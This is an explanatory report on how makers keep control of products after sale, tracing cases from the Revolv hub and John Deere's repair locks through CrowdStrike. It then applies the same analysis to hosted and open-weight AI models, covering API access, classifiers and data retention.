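# Vendor control over AI systems after they reach the customer

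## What a maker can still control after a sale

Post-sale control is any power a maker keeps to observe, restrict, change or disable a product after a customer has it. Such control was rare when household goods were purely mechanical, because a manufacturer had no practical way to reach a toaster in somebody's kitchen. Software and network connections now let makers of televisions, watches, door locks and cars alter their products years after selling them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have similar power over any model they run on their own computers for customers, but they give up most of it when they publish a model for anyone to download.

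### The Revolv hub

The Revolv hub, a small household device, shows how far a maker's control can go after a sale. It went on sale in about September 2013 for $299 and let people run their light bulbs, locks, thermostats and sound systems from one phone app. According to a letter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, the app reached the hub through the home's Wi-Fi and through a cloud service, meaning computers that Revolv ran elsewhere (FTC, 2016). Users could have the lights come on at a set hour or when their phone came near the house.

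Nest, a maker of smart-home devices and a sister company of Google, bought Revolv in October 2014. It stopped selling the hub but kept the cloud service running. In late February 2016, it told owners that the hub and app would stop working on 15 May. (The FTC's letter dates the shutdown to 19 June.) Nothing was wrong with the hubs. According to the notice to owners, which The Next Web reprinted, the team was putting all its energy into a newer Nest product and had no resources left for the old one.

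Fortune (2016) reported that few people noticed the decision until 4 April, when a Revolv owner named Arlo Gilbert attacked it in a blog post. *Regulation through “bricking”* (Tusikov, 2019) quotes Gilbert's list of what was about to stop working at his home: the landscape lighting, the motion-sensing security lights and a home-made system to deter burglars during holidays. This is usually called bricking, which means making a device useless, or much less useful, through its software or by ending the service it needs.

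Revolv had sold the hub with a "lifetime subscription". Nest at first offered to settle complaints case by case, but within a couple of weeks it was refunding the full price. The law professor Aaron Perzanowski, in *FTC's Revolv investigation*, suspected that the regulator's interest was a large part of the reason. FTC staff had worried that reasonable buyers would not expect a working hub to become unusable and could not have avoided the loss. They closed the case, citing the refunds and the small number of hubs sold, but added that this did not mean Nest had acted legally. The case therefore set no rule. The refunds also did not get owners' lights and locks working again. Perzanowski guessed that some owners would rather have adapted the hub's code and kept using it, but it was doubtful that copyright law allowed this.

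### Tethers and licences

The vocabulary for such products comes largely from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*. Owners of personal computers could install anybody's code, good or bad, and Zittrain argued that viruses and crashes would drive people towards devices that only the vendor could alter. He called these devices appliances because they are easy to use and hard to tinker with, and tethered because the vendor can easily change them remotely at any time after the sale. A tethered appliance is therefore in effect "rented instead of owned", even when the buyer pays the whole price up front.

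Perzanowski later emphasized dependence. In Case Western Reserve University's *Living in a 'tethered' economy* (2020), he defines tethering as a business strategy in which the seller keeps a continuing connection to the product by making it rely on the company for its ordinary use. A vendor can then disable a device by ending a service it needs, as Nest did, without having to send an update.

Courts can also order vendors to use the control they keep over products they have sold. TiVo, which had introduced the digital video recorder, sued the satellite broadcaster EchoStar in 2004 for copying its patented technology, and won. In August 2006 a Texas court gave EchoStar thirty days to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes that customers already had. The millions of boxes in people's homes regularly contacted EchoStar for new software, so the company could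 have obeyed by loading a single update onto its central server. The order was on hold when Zittrain wrote, and no recorder had yet been disabled. But he saw that although no court would send officers from house to house to seize bootleg records, a court can reach tethered devices in every home by giving an order to one company. A mistaken order reaches as many homes as a sound one, and so does an order from a government that answers to no independent court.

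Zittrain also acknowledged an argument on the other side, that a court can be more willing to allow a product's release if it can order a recall later. The same reasoning applies to a developer with an AI model whose risks nobody can fully measure. Releasing the model early is less risky if the developer can withdraw it.

The licence is the legal counterpart of the tether. A person who buys a smart device owns the hardware, but the maker keeps its rights in the software and grants only conditional permission to use it. Copyright makes this possible because it lets the owner of a program decide who may copy or modify it. Licensing appeals to makers because selling the software outright would give the buyer the usual rights of ownership. Perzanowski and Schultz point out in *The End of Ownership* that the owner of a printed book can keep it for ever, lend it, resell it or leave it to someone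 in a will; a licence can withhold all of these rights.

Perzanowski and Schultz's best-known example is Amazon's deletion of George Orwell's *1984* from the Kindles of customers who had paid for it, after a dispute with a publisher. Amazon refunded the customers, and its terms stated that Kindle content "is licensed, not sold, to you". Defenders of licensing reply that customers can pay less by taking only the rights they want. Perzanowski and Schultz grant that this sometimes happens, but object that most buyers do not know which rights they are getting. Device makers can be blunter than Amazon about their terms. Tusikov found that Nest told customers who did not want automatic updates that their remedy was "to stop using the Product".

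### Five powers

Five verbs cover most of what a maker can do to a product through a tether: observe, refuse, change, restrict and withdraw.

A maker can *observe* a product by collecting information about how customers use it. Zittrain notes that TiVo's recorders sent the company data on which scenes people replayed, which let it calculate that viewers had replayed Janet Jackson's "wardrobe malfunction" at the 2004 Super Bowl three times as often as anything else in the broadcast. A developer that runs an AI model for customers can likewise record every request they send and every answer they get.

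To *refuse* is to block a particular use when someone attempts it. Keurig's 2014 coffee machine would not brew other companies' coffee and displayed a message telling the owner to buy Keurig's. An AI developer can filter requests before they reach its model, blocking a request for help making a nerve agent but allowing the same customer's next question.

A maker *changes* a product when it alters how the product works while leaving it in service. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019) gives an example that helped customers. In May 2018, *Consumer Reports* criticised the stopping distance of Tesla's Model 3, and Tesla sent the cars a software update that shortened it by nineteen feet. With an AI model, the developer might put a newer version behind the same name, and a customer's program would start getting different answers to the same prompts.

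A maker *restricts* a product when it removes part of what the product does or limits who may use it and how much. Nokia made owners of its smart scales accept an update that disabled a key feature. An AI model's developer can cap an account's daily requests or block a whole country from the service.

A maker can *withdraw* a product by ending access altogether, as Nest did with Revolv. When an AI developer stops running a model, every program that depends on it gets an error message instead of an answer. A maker can also withdraw access from a single customer. Crootof describes a seller of internet-connected garage-door openers who deactivated a customer's device in response to a bad review on Amazon.

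These powers overlap, and observation tends to make the others more effective. Crootof points out that car-rental companies had long forbidden customers to leave the state but could seldom tell when someone did until satellite tracking became available. One renter who expected a bill of $259.51 had to pay $3,405.05 because the company charged a dollar for each mile after the car crossed the state line.

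### What owners gain and lose

Owners benefit from the connection too. Tusikov observes that customers may not reliably install security updates themselves, so a maker that installs them automatically can close holes that might otherwise stay open. Makers can also add features to goods they have already sold, and they may pass on savings. In Crootof's example, a lender that can disable a car remotely is more willing to lend to a risky borrower.

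Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 is probably the strongest case for letting makers keep control of a product after a sale. In the summer of 2016 the phones began to overheat and catch fire because of a faulty battery design. A recall brought back more than 90 per cent of them, and Samsung disabled the rest with an update that stopped them from charging. Some owners had presumably ignored every warning, and it is hard to think of another method that would have reached them so quickly.

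In *The Tethered Economy*, Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski weigh the benefits of connected products against what they call their pathologies. They compare customers who cannot easily take their data or other devices to a rival with captive visitors to an amusement park, who must buy whatever is on sale inside. Sellers have always written long contracts in their own favour, but they used to need legal proceedings to enforce them, whereas software can now impose the penalty automatically. This harms both individual buyers and competition, and in the writers' view each harm makes the other worse.

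The most obvious harm to customers is lost function, and how much is lost depends on how much of the product runs on the maker's servers. When the lighting company TCP switched off a server in 2016, its smart bulbs could no longer take remote commands, but they still gave light. A Revolv hub did not work at all without its service. Perzanowski has proposed letting consumers disconnect products from their makers, which would protect the owner of a smart bulb from unwanted changes but would not have helped the owner of a Revolv. He has also proposed that sellers disclose how long they expect a product to last, which would have helped both owners.

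This scholarship is based on individual cases and the wording of licences, which are enough to establish what companies can do and have sometimes done. None of it measures how often makers abuse the power.

### When remote interference injures someone

Crootof is concerned with physical harm. She uses "remote interference" to mean a company altering or deactivating a device from a distance, either through an update or by ending a service. Her opening example is the starter-interrupt device, which lets a lender remotely stop a borrower's car from starting a few days after a missed payment. Borrowers have reported being unable to take a child to the emergency room, and cars have shut off while idling at an intersection. One man alleged that his lender kept shutting off his car even when he had paid on time.

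Crootof argues that American law blocks nearly every claim an injured customer might bring. The customer has usually accepted terms of service that mention the possibility of interference and disclaim liability for it. Even if a court strikes out the disclaimer as grossly unfair, a claim for breach of warranty may still fail, because implied warranties apply to goods and a connected device is partly a service. Suits for wrongful interference with property also fail, because the contract gave notice that interference might happen.

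That leaves product liability and negligence. The standards for a defective product are hard to apply when the device did exactly what its maker told it to do. In negligence cases, judges have not settled what care a company owes before it switches something off. Causation is also hard to prove. If a company disables a smart lock and a burglar walks in, the burglar looks like the cause, and the company may escape both damages and bad publicity. Crootof concludes that the technology has raised the risk to consumers without a matching rise in companies' liability. She proposes that courts and legislatures limit the disclaimers and recognise new duties, including an implied warranty that any interference will be reasonable.

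Much of this predicts how judges would rule, and it concerns consumers who suffer bodily injury or property damage. The typical customer of an AI developer is a business, which mostly loses money if it loses access to a model. Crootof notes that American tort law already bars many claims for purely financial loss, so such a customer has little to rely on beyond its contract.

### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

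Whether an AI developer has the five powers at all depends on where the model's weights are. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a large model has billions of them. To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers and runs them through a long series of calculations with the weights. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. A copy works as well as the original and needs no contact with the developer.

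A hosted model, including its weights, stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The customer's software sends requests and receives answers over a network through an interface called an API. This makes a hosted model about as tethered as a product can be, because every use goes through the maker's or its partner's computers. If the connection ends, the customer has nothing that works, whereas a smart light bulb that loses its connection can still work as an ordinary bulb.

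An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, usually under a licence. The licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer can enforce it only as it would any other contract or copyright, by finding the offender and going to court. Many customers self-host such a model, meaning they run it on machines that they or their contractors control. The developer then cannot see what customers ask the model or switch it off. It can publish an improved version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Zittrain wrote that musicians in the age of vinyl could record a song again but never recall the old records, and developers of open-weight models are in the same position.

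In 2016, Samsung and Nest each disabled a device that customers had paid for. Samsung did it because its phones were catching fire, and Nest because it had moved on to a newer product. An AI developer that can cut off someone using its model to plan an attack can also cut off a clinic whose appointment system is built on that model, perhaps by mistake or because a court has ordered it. The difficulty is deciding how much of this power a developer should keep.

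## Learning from remote control of cars, tractors and home devices

Vehicle makers had remote switches before AI developers did, and in the best-known case nearly everybody approved of their use. In the spring of 2022, Russian soldiers occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership. CNN, citing an unnamed local businessman, reported that the owners tracked the machines by GPS and that some ended up in Chechnya, about 700 miles away. The combine harvesters would not start there because somebody had locked them remotely. CNN did not establish whether the dealership or Deere itself had sent the command.

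The lock kept the thieves from using the machines but did not recover them. CNN's source thought the thieves were looking for someone in Russia who could bypass the lock, and that they could still sell the harvesters for parts if that failed. The writer Cory Doctorow warned at the time that a company able to stop a stolen combine in Chechnya can also stop one that a farmer has paid for, and so can anyone who breaks into its systems or has the legal power to give it orders.

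### Trains and buses

In Poland, several trains stopped working without anyone sending them a command. The regional railway Koleje Dolnośląskie had sent its Impuls trains for a major overhaul in 2022 to SPS, an independent workshop that won the work over the trains' manufacturer, Newag. SPS reassembled the trains according to the manual and found nothing wrong with them, but could not get them to move. It hired three security researchers from a group called Dragon Sector, who extracted the software from the trains' control computers and worked out what it did.

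In December 2023, the researchers said publicly that they had found code that immobilised a train after it had stood still for a number of days, and code that did so when the train's position matched the coordinates of workshops belonging to Newag's competitors. Some trains reacted to a replaced component. On some, an undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab released the lock. Newag denied writing any such code, suggested that others had tampered with the software, and later sued the researchers and SPS.

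If the researchers are right, the railway lost the use of trains it owned, and SPS nearly lost its reputation even though it had done its work properly. SPS, not a regulator or court, got the trains running again, by paying people with a rare skill to analyse the software. An operator without that option would probably have concluded that independent workshops couldn't do the job and gone back to Newag.

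In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested whether the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could stop one of its buses remotely. Ruter drove a new Yutong bus and an older one from the Dutch maker VDL into an underground mine, where outside signals could not interfere with the tests. It found that the Chinese company had remote access to each Yutong bus for software updates and diagnostics, and that this access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable, though nobody has accused the company of stopping one. The VDL bus had no equipment for receiving updates over the air.

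Yutong said that it followed the law wherever its buses ran and used the data for maintenance and improvement. That may well be true, but testing a bus can show only what its maker is able to do, so Ruter focused on limiting that ability. It announced stricter security requirements for future purchases and began developing ways to inspect updates before they reached a bus. It also noted that removing the SIM card would disconnect a bus, though the bus would then lose the benefits of being connected. A customer of a hosted AI model can't physically disconnect it in this way, because the model runs on somebody else's computers.

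### Features that disappeared after purchase

Tesla got into a dispute with the buyer of a used car after switching off two of its driver-assistance features, according to the law firm Munck Wilson. Tesla had bought back the car, a 2017 Model S, under California's lemon law, which protects buyers of defective cars, and sold it at auction to a dealer. The dealer resold it with the two features, Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self Driving Capability, listed on the window sticker. Together they normally added $8,000 to the price. During a routine software update, Tesla audited its records, concluded that nobody had paid for the features on this car and disabled them.

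Tesla was able to disable the features itself, and it did so because of an entry in its own records. The buyer who lost them had dealt only with the dealer and had no reason to doubt the sticker. Tesla restored the features in February 2020, after the press had reported the story. A buyer whose complaint attracted less attention would have had to argue with the dealer about the sticker or with Tesla about the licence. Munck Wilson thinks a maker could probably not defend disabling an essential function, such as driving, but that non-essential features are "fair game" for pricing schemes. That is a prediction about how courts would rule, and it leaves open who decides which features are essential. Someone who paid extra for a car that steers itself on the motorway might well consider that feature essential.

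In 2025, Echelon, which makes exercise bikes and rowing machines, released a firmware update that made several models need a constant connection to the company even for manual workouts, according to Fight to Repair's *Gotcha! How Smart Device Makers Are Using Software Updates To Seize Control*, from the newsletter of a repair-advocacy group. Owners had previously been able to do simple workouts offline. The update also blocked QZ, an independent app that had linked Echelon machines to rival fitness services for more than five years. Some customers complained that the update had installed itself without clear notice.

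The bikes still worked as long as Echelon's servers did, so part of what owners lost was the assurance that they could still pedal against a set resistance if the company failed. Fight to Repair gives a harsher example from Norway, where the smart-home hub maker Futurehome went bankrupt. Its new owners imposed a fee of about $117 a year on roughly 30,000 existing customers, and an update disabled even the hub's local functions for anyone who did not pay. Google took a milder approach with its oldest Nest thermostats in October 2025, removing them from its apps but leaving them able to control the heating.

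### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike accidentally disabled millions of its customers' machines. Its security software, Falcon, runs in the innermost part of Windows so that it can catch attacks that ordinary programs would miss. Several times a day, CrowdStrike sends Falcon small files describing new attacks. One of that morning's files required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information when it had received only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing item from memory it should not have accessed, and because it was running so deep in Windows, the error crashed the whole system.

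Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. But large organisations buy this kind of software, so airlines, hospitals and banks were badly affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That prevented new crashes but did not fix most of the computers that had already failed, because they crashed again on restarting, before they could download a correction. Staff had to go from machine to machine deleting the file by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days and put its losses at $500 million. Delta sued CrowdStrike, which replied that their contract capped its liability at a small fraction of that sum.

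Many customers had set Falcon to stay one or two versions behind the latest release so that others would discover the faults first. This did not help them, because the setting applied to the program and not to the small detection files. CrowdStrike had also sent the file to everyone at once, after a faulty checking tool had passed it. The company has since begun releasing such files in stages and letting customers choose when to take them. But a customer that waits a day for a new file remains open that day to the attack the file is meant to detect.

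An AI developer that updates a hosted model also reaches every customer with one change. It can recover faster than CrowdStrike could, because the model runs on its own computers and it can restore the old version without anyone having to fix customers' machines in person. Actions that customers' programs took in the meantime are harder to reverse.

### The John Deere repair dispute

The longest dispute over software locks concerns John Deere, the maker of the combines that stopped in Chechnya. A modern tractor contains many small computers, called electronic control units, which run the engine and other systems. A mechanic who replaces one of these units must load software onto it and pair it with the tractor before it will work. Some emissions faults put a tractor into "limp mode", which reduces its power until someone with the right software resets it.

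Deere supplied its full tool for these jobs, Service ADVISOR, only to its authorised dealers. Farmers and independent repairers could get a reduced version. According to *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*, an account of the litigation by the law firm Paul, Weiss, that version could not reprogram control units, run full diagnostics or access Deere's database of known problems and solutions. An independent mechanic might therefore know which part had failed and have a new one, but still be unable to finish the repair. A farmer whose combine stops during harvest may lose part of the crop while waiting for a dealer.

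The FTC, which enforces US competition and consumer law, sued Deere in January 2025 with Illinois and Minnesota. Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined the next month. They alleged that Deere had monopolised the repairs that require its full tool, raising prices and causing delays. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the complaint cited internal documents in which Deere treated the restrictions as a way to sell more parts. Deere called the suit baseless. *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026) reports that Deere also argued it could not monopolise a service it did not provide, since dealers do the repairs.

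Judge Iain Johnston rejected that argument in June 2025. He reasoned that Deere could keep competitors out of the repair market, whether or not it employed any mechanics, because it decided who could have the tool. He also thought that farmers who knew about the restrictions when they bought a tractor might not have understood how much those restrictions would cost them over the tractor's life. These rulings decided only whether the case could go ahead, and no court tested the allegations at trial.

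Manufacturers defend such locks mainly on grounds of safety and intellectual property. Grinvald and Tur-Sinai (2019), in *Intellectual Property Law and the Right to Repair*, accept that a network of authorised repairers can reflect a legitimate concern for quality, but find it more troubling when the maker also withholds information and parts from everyone else. In Deere's case the safety argument has some substance. The software that a repairer loads into a control unit also limits the engine's power and emissions, and a person who can rewrite it freely can remove those limits. Security is another concern, because a tool that resets an immobiliser is useful to a thief. But *Nixing the Fix*, the FTC's 2021 report to Congress, found little evidence for the reasons that manufacturers in general had given for restricting repair.

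The settlement announced on 8 July 2026 suggests that a much narrower lock would have met most of these concerns. Under the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, Deere must for ten years offer owners and independent repairers tools equivalent to those its dealers have, including tools to reprogram control units and to reset electronic locks and immobilisers for repair. The tools may still require a secure login, and Deere may make an independent repairer obtain the owner's consent. Owners can override an emissions shutdown only in connection with a repair. According to RFD-TV's *Deere Settlement Gives Farmers Repair Claim Deadline Window*, a separate settlement with farmers also limits changes to core software and factory performance settings.

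The order leaves Deere with some control. Deere may supply the tools by subscription, so farmers' ability to repair their tractors will depend on a continuing relationship with the company. It need not share a new tool until more than half of its dealer locations have it. For a few models with engines from an outside manufacturer, which the order calls "Company A", some functions will be available only once that manufacturer agrees. Deere has until 31 December 2026 to provide offline reprogramming and diagnosis, which matter on farms with poor reception.

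Deere agreed to follow the order while waiting for the judge to approve it, and admitted no wrongdoing. In late July the FTC still listed the case as pending. Once the judge signs, the FTC and the states can ask the court to hold Deere in contempt for a breach and to extend the order beyond ten years. This is a large change from the memorandums Deere signed earlier, which had little or no means of enforcement. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports that the tools and parts promised in those memorandums were often unavailable, inferior or very expensive.

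Farmers' compensation comes from the class action, which is separate from the FTC's order and the only one of the two that pays them. Deere agreed in April 2026 to pay $99 million to people who had bought dealer repairs since January 2018. Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026), a farm group's guide for claimants, says lawyers' fees and expenses could take up to $51 million. Taking that much would leave at most $48 million, or about $240 each if all of the estimated 200,000 members claimed. 404 Media, assuming lower fees, estimated $395 each. Payments depend on hours of dealer labour, not spending on parts, but members give up their claims over parts too. Members who do nothing receive no money and still lose the right to sue.

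404 Media's sources considered the class settlement's repair terms much weaker than the FTC's. Deere and the farmers' lawyers have since narrowed the gap by amending their agreement so that both settlements cover the same repair tools, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). The money is still in dispute. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and former lead plaintiff, has asked the court to suspend the deadlines because, he says, the claims records omit invoices, contain duplicates and include repairs to machines that farmers had already sold. Martin's *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* (2026) reports that the court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 4 December. The judge is due to consider final approval on 19 January 2027.

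### What owners may do about a lock

In the United States, copyright law is the first obstacle to getting past a software lock. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including the software in a tractor or an exercise bike. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Since the 2015 round, an exemption has let owners break locks to repair vehicles, including tractors. The 2018 round let owners have someone else do the repairs and added household appliances and smart-home devices. In 2024 the Librarian added commercial food-preparation equipment, after a campaign about broken ice-cream machines.

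The exemptions are of limited use. They lapse unless the Librarian renews them, and they only permit a person to break a lock. Another part of section 1201 bans distributing the tools for doing so, and the Librarian has no power to lift that ban. When a group that campaigns for owners' rights offered a $20,000 bounty for a way to restore the offline functions of Echelon's bikes, a developer named Ricky Witherspoon succeeded within weeks. He did not release his software because he feared breaking the law, and most cyclists cannot write their own.

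Permission to break a software lock does not help when a device stops working because its server is gone, as happened with the Revolv hub. Customers of a hosted AI model are in the same position, because the model runs on servers they do not control and they have no lock to break.

Owners have stronger rights under patent law. Lexmark sold some printer cartridges at a discount on condition that buyers used them once and returned them only to Lexmark. A small company, Impression Products, bought used cartridges, refilled them and resold them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a patent holder's rights in an article end when it sells the article, whatever conditions it attaches, a rule known as exhaustion. Lexmark could still try to enforce its contract against the original buyers, but it could not use patent law against Impression. The ruling helps software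 users much less, because makers usually license software rather than sell it. Tesla's buyer could therefore own the car and still have a weak claim to the software that steered it.

American states have passed laws that require manufacturers to help with repairs. When Grinvald and Tur-Sinai wrote in 2019, twenty states were considering such bills for electronics and none had passed one. Since then New York, Minnesota, California, Oregon and others have passed them, and Colorado adopted a law for farm equipment in 2023. These laws generally require makers to supply parts, manuals and tools to owners and independent shops on fair terms. Oregon's also restricts parts pairing, the practice of making a device reject a replacement part until the maker approves it. Coverage varies widely, and Minnesota's law, for example, excludes farm equipment.

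The European Union's repair directive has applied since 31 July 2026. Makers of listed products, including washing machines, refrigerators and smartphones, must repair them on request, for free or at a reasonable price, even after the legal guarantee expires. They may not use contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repair unless they have "legitimate and objective" reasons, which can include protecting intellectual property. The maker therefore has to justify any lock. But the directive protects consumers and covers only the listed goods, so it would not have helped the Polish railway.

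A 2019 directive on digital content limits how a trader may change an app or online service that it supplies to a consumer for a continuing period. The trader may go beyond what is needed to keep the service working properly only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the trader explains the change clearly. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the consumer is entitled to advance notice, and can generally cancel without charge within 30 days unless the trader lets them keep the old version. Software built into goods such as an exercise bike falls under a companion directive, which makes the seller responsible for defects and for necessary updates.

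These rules come close to what a customer of a changing AI model would want, but they apply only to consumers. A business that builds its operations on a hosted model has to negotiate the same protections itself.

### The request to the FTC

American consumers have no comparable general rule. In September 2024, the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, the consumer-advocacy group U.S. PIRG and more than a dozen other signatories wrote to the FTC asking for guidance on software tethering (Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG, 2024). They complained that the FTC's investigation of Revolv had changed little, because companies were still doing the same thing eight years later.

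One example is the Snoo, a $1,695 connected bassinet. In 2024 its maker moved several advertised features into a subscription costing $19.99 a month. People who had already bought one kept the features, but anyone who bought it from them second-hand would have to pay. Parents use a bassinet for a few months and then sell it, so the change lowered the resale value for existing owners even though their own bassinets worked as before. In May 2024 Spotify told buyers of its $89.99 Car Thing, a music controller for cars, that the device would stop working that December. Other companies had ended support well. Ecobee, for example, supported its first thermostats for 16 years, and they continued to control the heating afterwards.

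The letter asked the FTC to promote five things:

- a guaranteed minimum period of support, printed on the packaging;
- core functions that go on working without a connection or updates;
- tools that let people reuse a device once support ends;
- protection for outsiders who make products that modify or revive a device;
- a programme to teach manufacturers to design for long life.

Disclosure alone would have done little for Echelon's customers, because the company still supported their machines. The requirement that core functions work without a connection would have prevented the update. That requirement cannot apply to a hosted AI model, which does nothing without its connection, so a guaranteed period of support matters more for hosted models.

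*Software Tethering of Consumer Products*, a November 2024 briefing by the law firm Debevoise, explained why the FTC was unlikely to make a formal rule. The procedure is so slow that the agency had completed fewer than ten such rules since 1975, at an average of six years each. A new administration was also about to take over. Informal guidance would be quicker but would not be binding. The FTC could still sue individual companies for deception or for unfairness, meaning a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits elsewhere.

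The day after Debevoise's briefing, FTC staff published a survey of 184 connected products. For nearly 89 per cent of them, the manufacturer's website did not list how long software updates would last. The staff warned that this omission might break existing law in some circumstances. No rule or guidance on tethering is known to have followed. In March 2025, according to Fight to Repair, Consumer Reports, U.S. PIRG and two other groups proposed a model bill to legislators that would require companies to disclose how long they will support connected products. The FTC's main success against software locks since then has been the Deere settlement, which rests on competition law and does not help bassinet owners.

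### Telling a protective lock from a commercial one

A maker can nearly always name some danger that its lock prevents, so a stated safety purpose is weak evidence that the lock is justified. PIRG's *Software lockouts shouldn't be the reason I can't use my car* describes how Scott Helme fitted another company's tow hitch to his Tesla Model Y and found that the car's software blocked Trailer Mode, which adjusts the driver-assistance systems for towing. Tesla's manual required its own $1,300 hitch, which had been out of stock for months. There are sound reasons to care what people attach to a car, but this hitch was already on and could pull a trailer, so the lock withheld a setting that would have made towing safer.

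How a lock behaves is better evidence of its purpose than how its maker describes it, and a good first check is what triggers it. A protective lock is triggered by a danger, such as a theft or a battery that may catch fire. If the trigger is the brand of a part or the location of a workshop, the lock is probably there to protect sales. Who can release the lock also matters. Where safety depends on skill, anyone who proves they have the skill should be able to get the key, even without a contract with the maker.

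The loss of function should be proportionate to the danger. Samsung had good reason to stop its last Galaxy Note 7 phones from charging, but Echelon disabled manual workouts that posed no danger. Profiting from a lock does not prove bad faith, but a maker's safety claims are more believable if it would keep the lock even at a loss. The people who depend on a product should also know that the lock exists and have some way to challenge a mistake. A maker may need to keep the details of an anti-theft system secret, but it has no such reason to hide the fact that a train will stop working in certain workshops.

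The Melitopol lock does well on nearly all of this. It was a response to theft, it locked out only the thieves, and nobody made money from it. It does worse on accountability. The public does not know who sent the command, what rules governed it, or how a farmer could get a machine unlocked if it were wrongly reported stolen.

Deere's repair lock, as it stood before the settlements, was mostly unjustified. Fitting a new control unit triggered it even when the mechanic had done the work well, and only an authorised dealer could release it. The lock could leave a whole combine unusable at harvest. If the complaint is right about the internal documents, Deere also valued the lock because it helped sell parts. The emissions limits and the immobiliser were protective, and the order before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois keeps a version of both while opening the rest.

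However, the two locks can't be fully separated. Once independent repairers can reset immobilisers, a dishonest one could restart a stolen machine. The order addresses this through checks on the repairer's login and authorisation for the particular machine, and it lets Deere require the owner's consent. Those checks will sometimes fail, and some farmers will lose machines that a dealer-only tool might have protected. But many more farmers need a repair during harvest than have a combine stolen, which is a good reason to accept the risk.

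## Choosing how to deliver the model

Deere had to build locks into its tractors to control them after the sale, but a developer that hosts an AI model needs no lock because it never hands the model over. Most of a developer's control after the sale therefore comes from an early choice about whose computers will run the model and who will hold a readable copy of its weights.

### Structured access and the release gradient

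Researchers began analyzing this choice in the early 2020s, when they were debating which models and code to publish. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) pointed out that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use without a copy. A developer can therefore keep the file and still let people use the model. Publishing only part of the information works badly by comparison. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Users who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot, and the others could do nothing with the model.

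Shevlane called the alternative structured access. It combines use controls, which govern who may use a model and for what, with controls that stop people from altering or reproducing it. On their own, use controls do little, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove the restrictions. His main example was GPT-3. OpenAI approved its users, set rules for what they built and could watch for violations, without giving them the weights.

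One objection is that this concentrates power in a few companies. Shevlane replied that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. Without such a body, though, the developer still sets those rules alone.

A year later, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged the options in six levels: fully closed, released in stages, hosted, available through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. The more open a system is, the more easily outsiders can study it and the less its developer can control it. A leak can also make a system more open than its developer planned. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and 12 days later somebody leaked the weights before the company had released them.

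Solaiman based the gradient on systems from 2018 to 2022. Companies have since begun to sell models that run in the customer's building but whose weights the customer cannot read. The gradient has no level for these models.

### One request to a hosted model

Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to summarise a patient's notes before discharge. The hospital's software sends the notes and an instruction over the internet, along with the model's name and an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the hospital's account.

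The developer's servers check the key first. If the developer has revoked it, the hospital gets an error message, though its other keys still work. Closing the account disables all its keys. The servers then compare the account's recent traffic with its limits and delay or reject any requests that exceed them, so a developer can slow a customer down just by lowering the limits.

The servers also check what each account is allowed to do. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a customer that has turned on health-privacy settings gets an error if a request uses a feature those settings do not cover, such as running code.

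Next, the servers look up the model's name and send the request to machines that run that model. At this step, the developer can switch customers to a newer version, reroute some requests to a different model or withdraw the model.

A classifier, usually a smaller model trained to recognise harmful requests, can block the notes before they reach the main model. The main model may also decline if its developer trained it to refuse such requests. As the main model writes, another classifier can read the output and stop it mid-sentence. Developers arrange these checks in different orders, but all the checks run on computers the customer does not control.

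The developer can keep a record at any step. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day storage of prompts and answers for its most capable models, even for most customers that previously had a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. If its automated systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years. Customers can still arrange zero retention for Anthropic's other models, but the company keeps the results of its safety classifiers even then.

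Some large customers did not like the new rule. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, cites reports that Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models and that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton barred Anthropic's models from proprietary cybersecurity work.

### Running the model elsewhere

Customers can also reach Anthropic's models through Bedrock, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). In that case, AWS checks the customer's credentials, applies the limits, and keeps any prompts covered by the 30-day rule in its own systems. Anthropic can still decide which models to offer there, but it would probably need Amazon's help to cut off one Bedrock customer quickly. On Claude Platform on AWS, despite the name, Anthropic handles the retained data itself.

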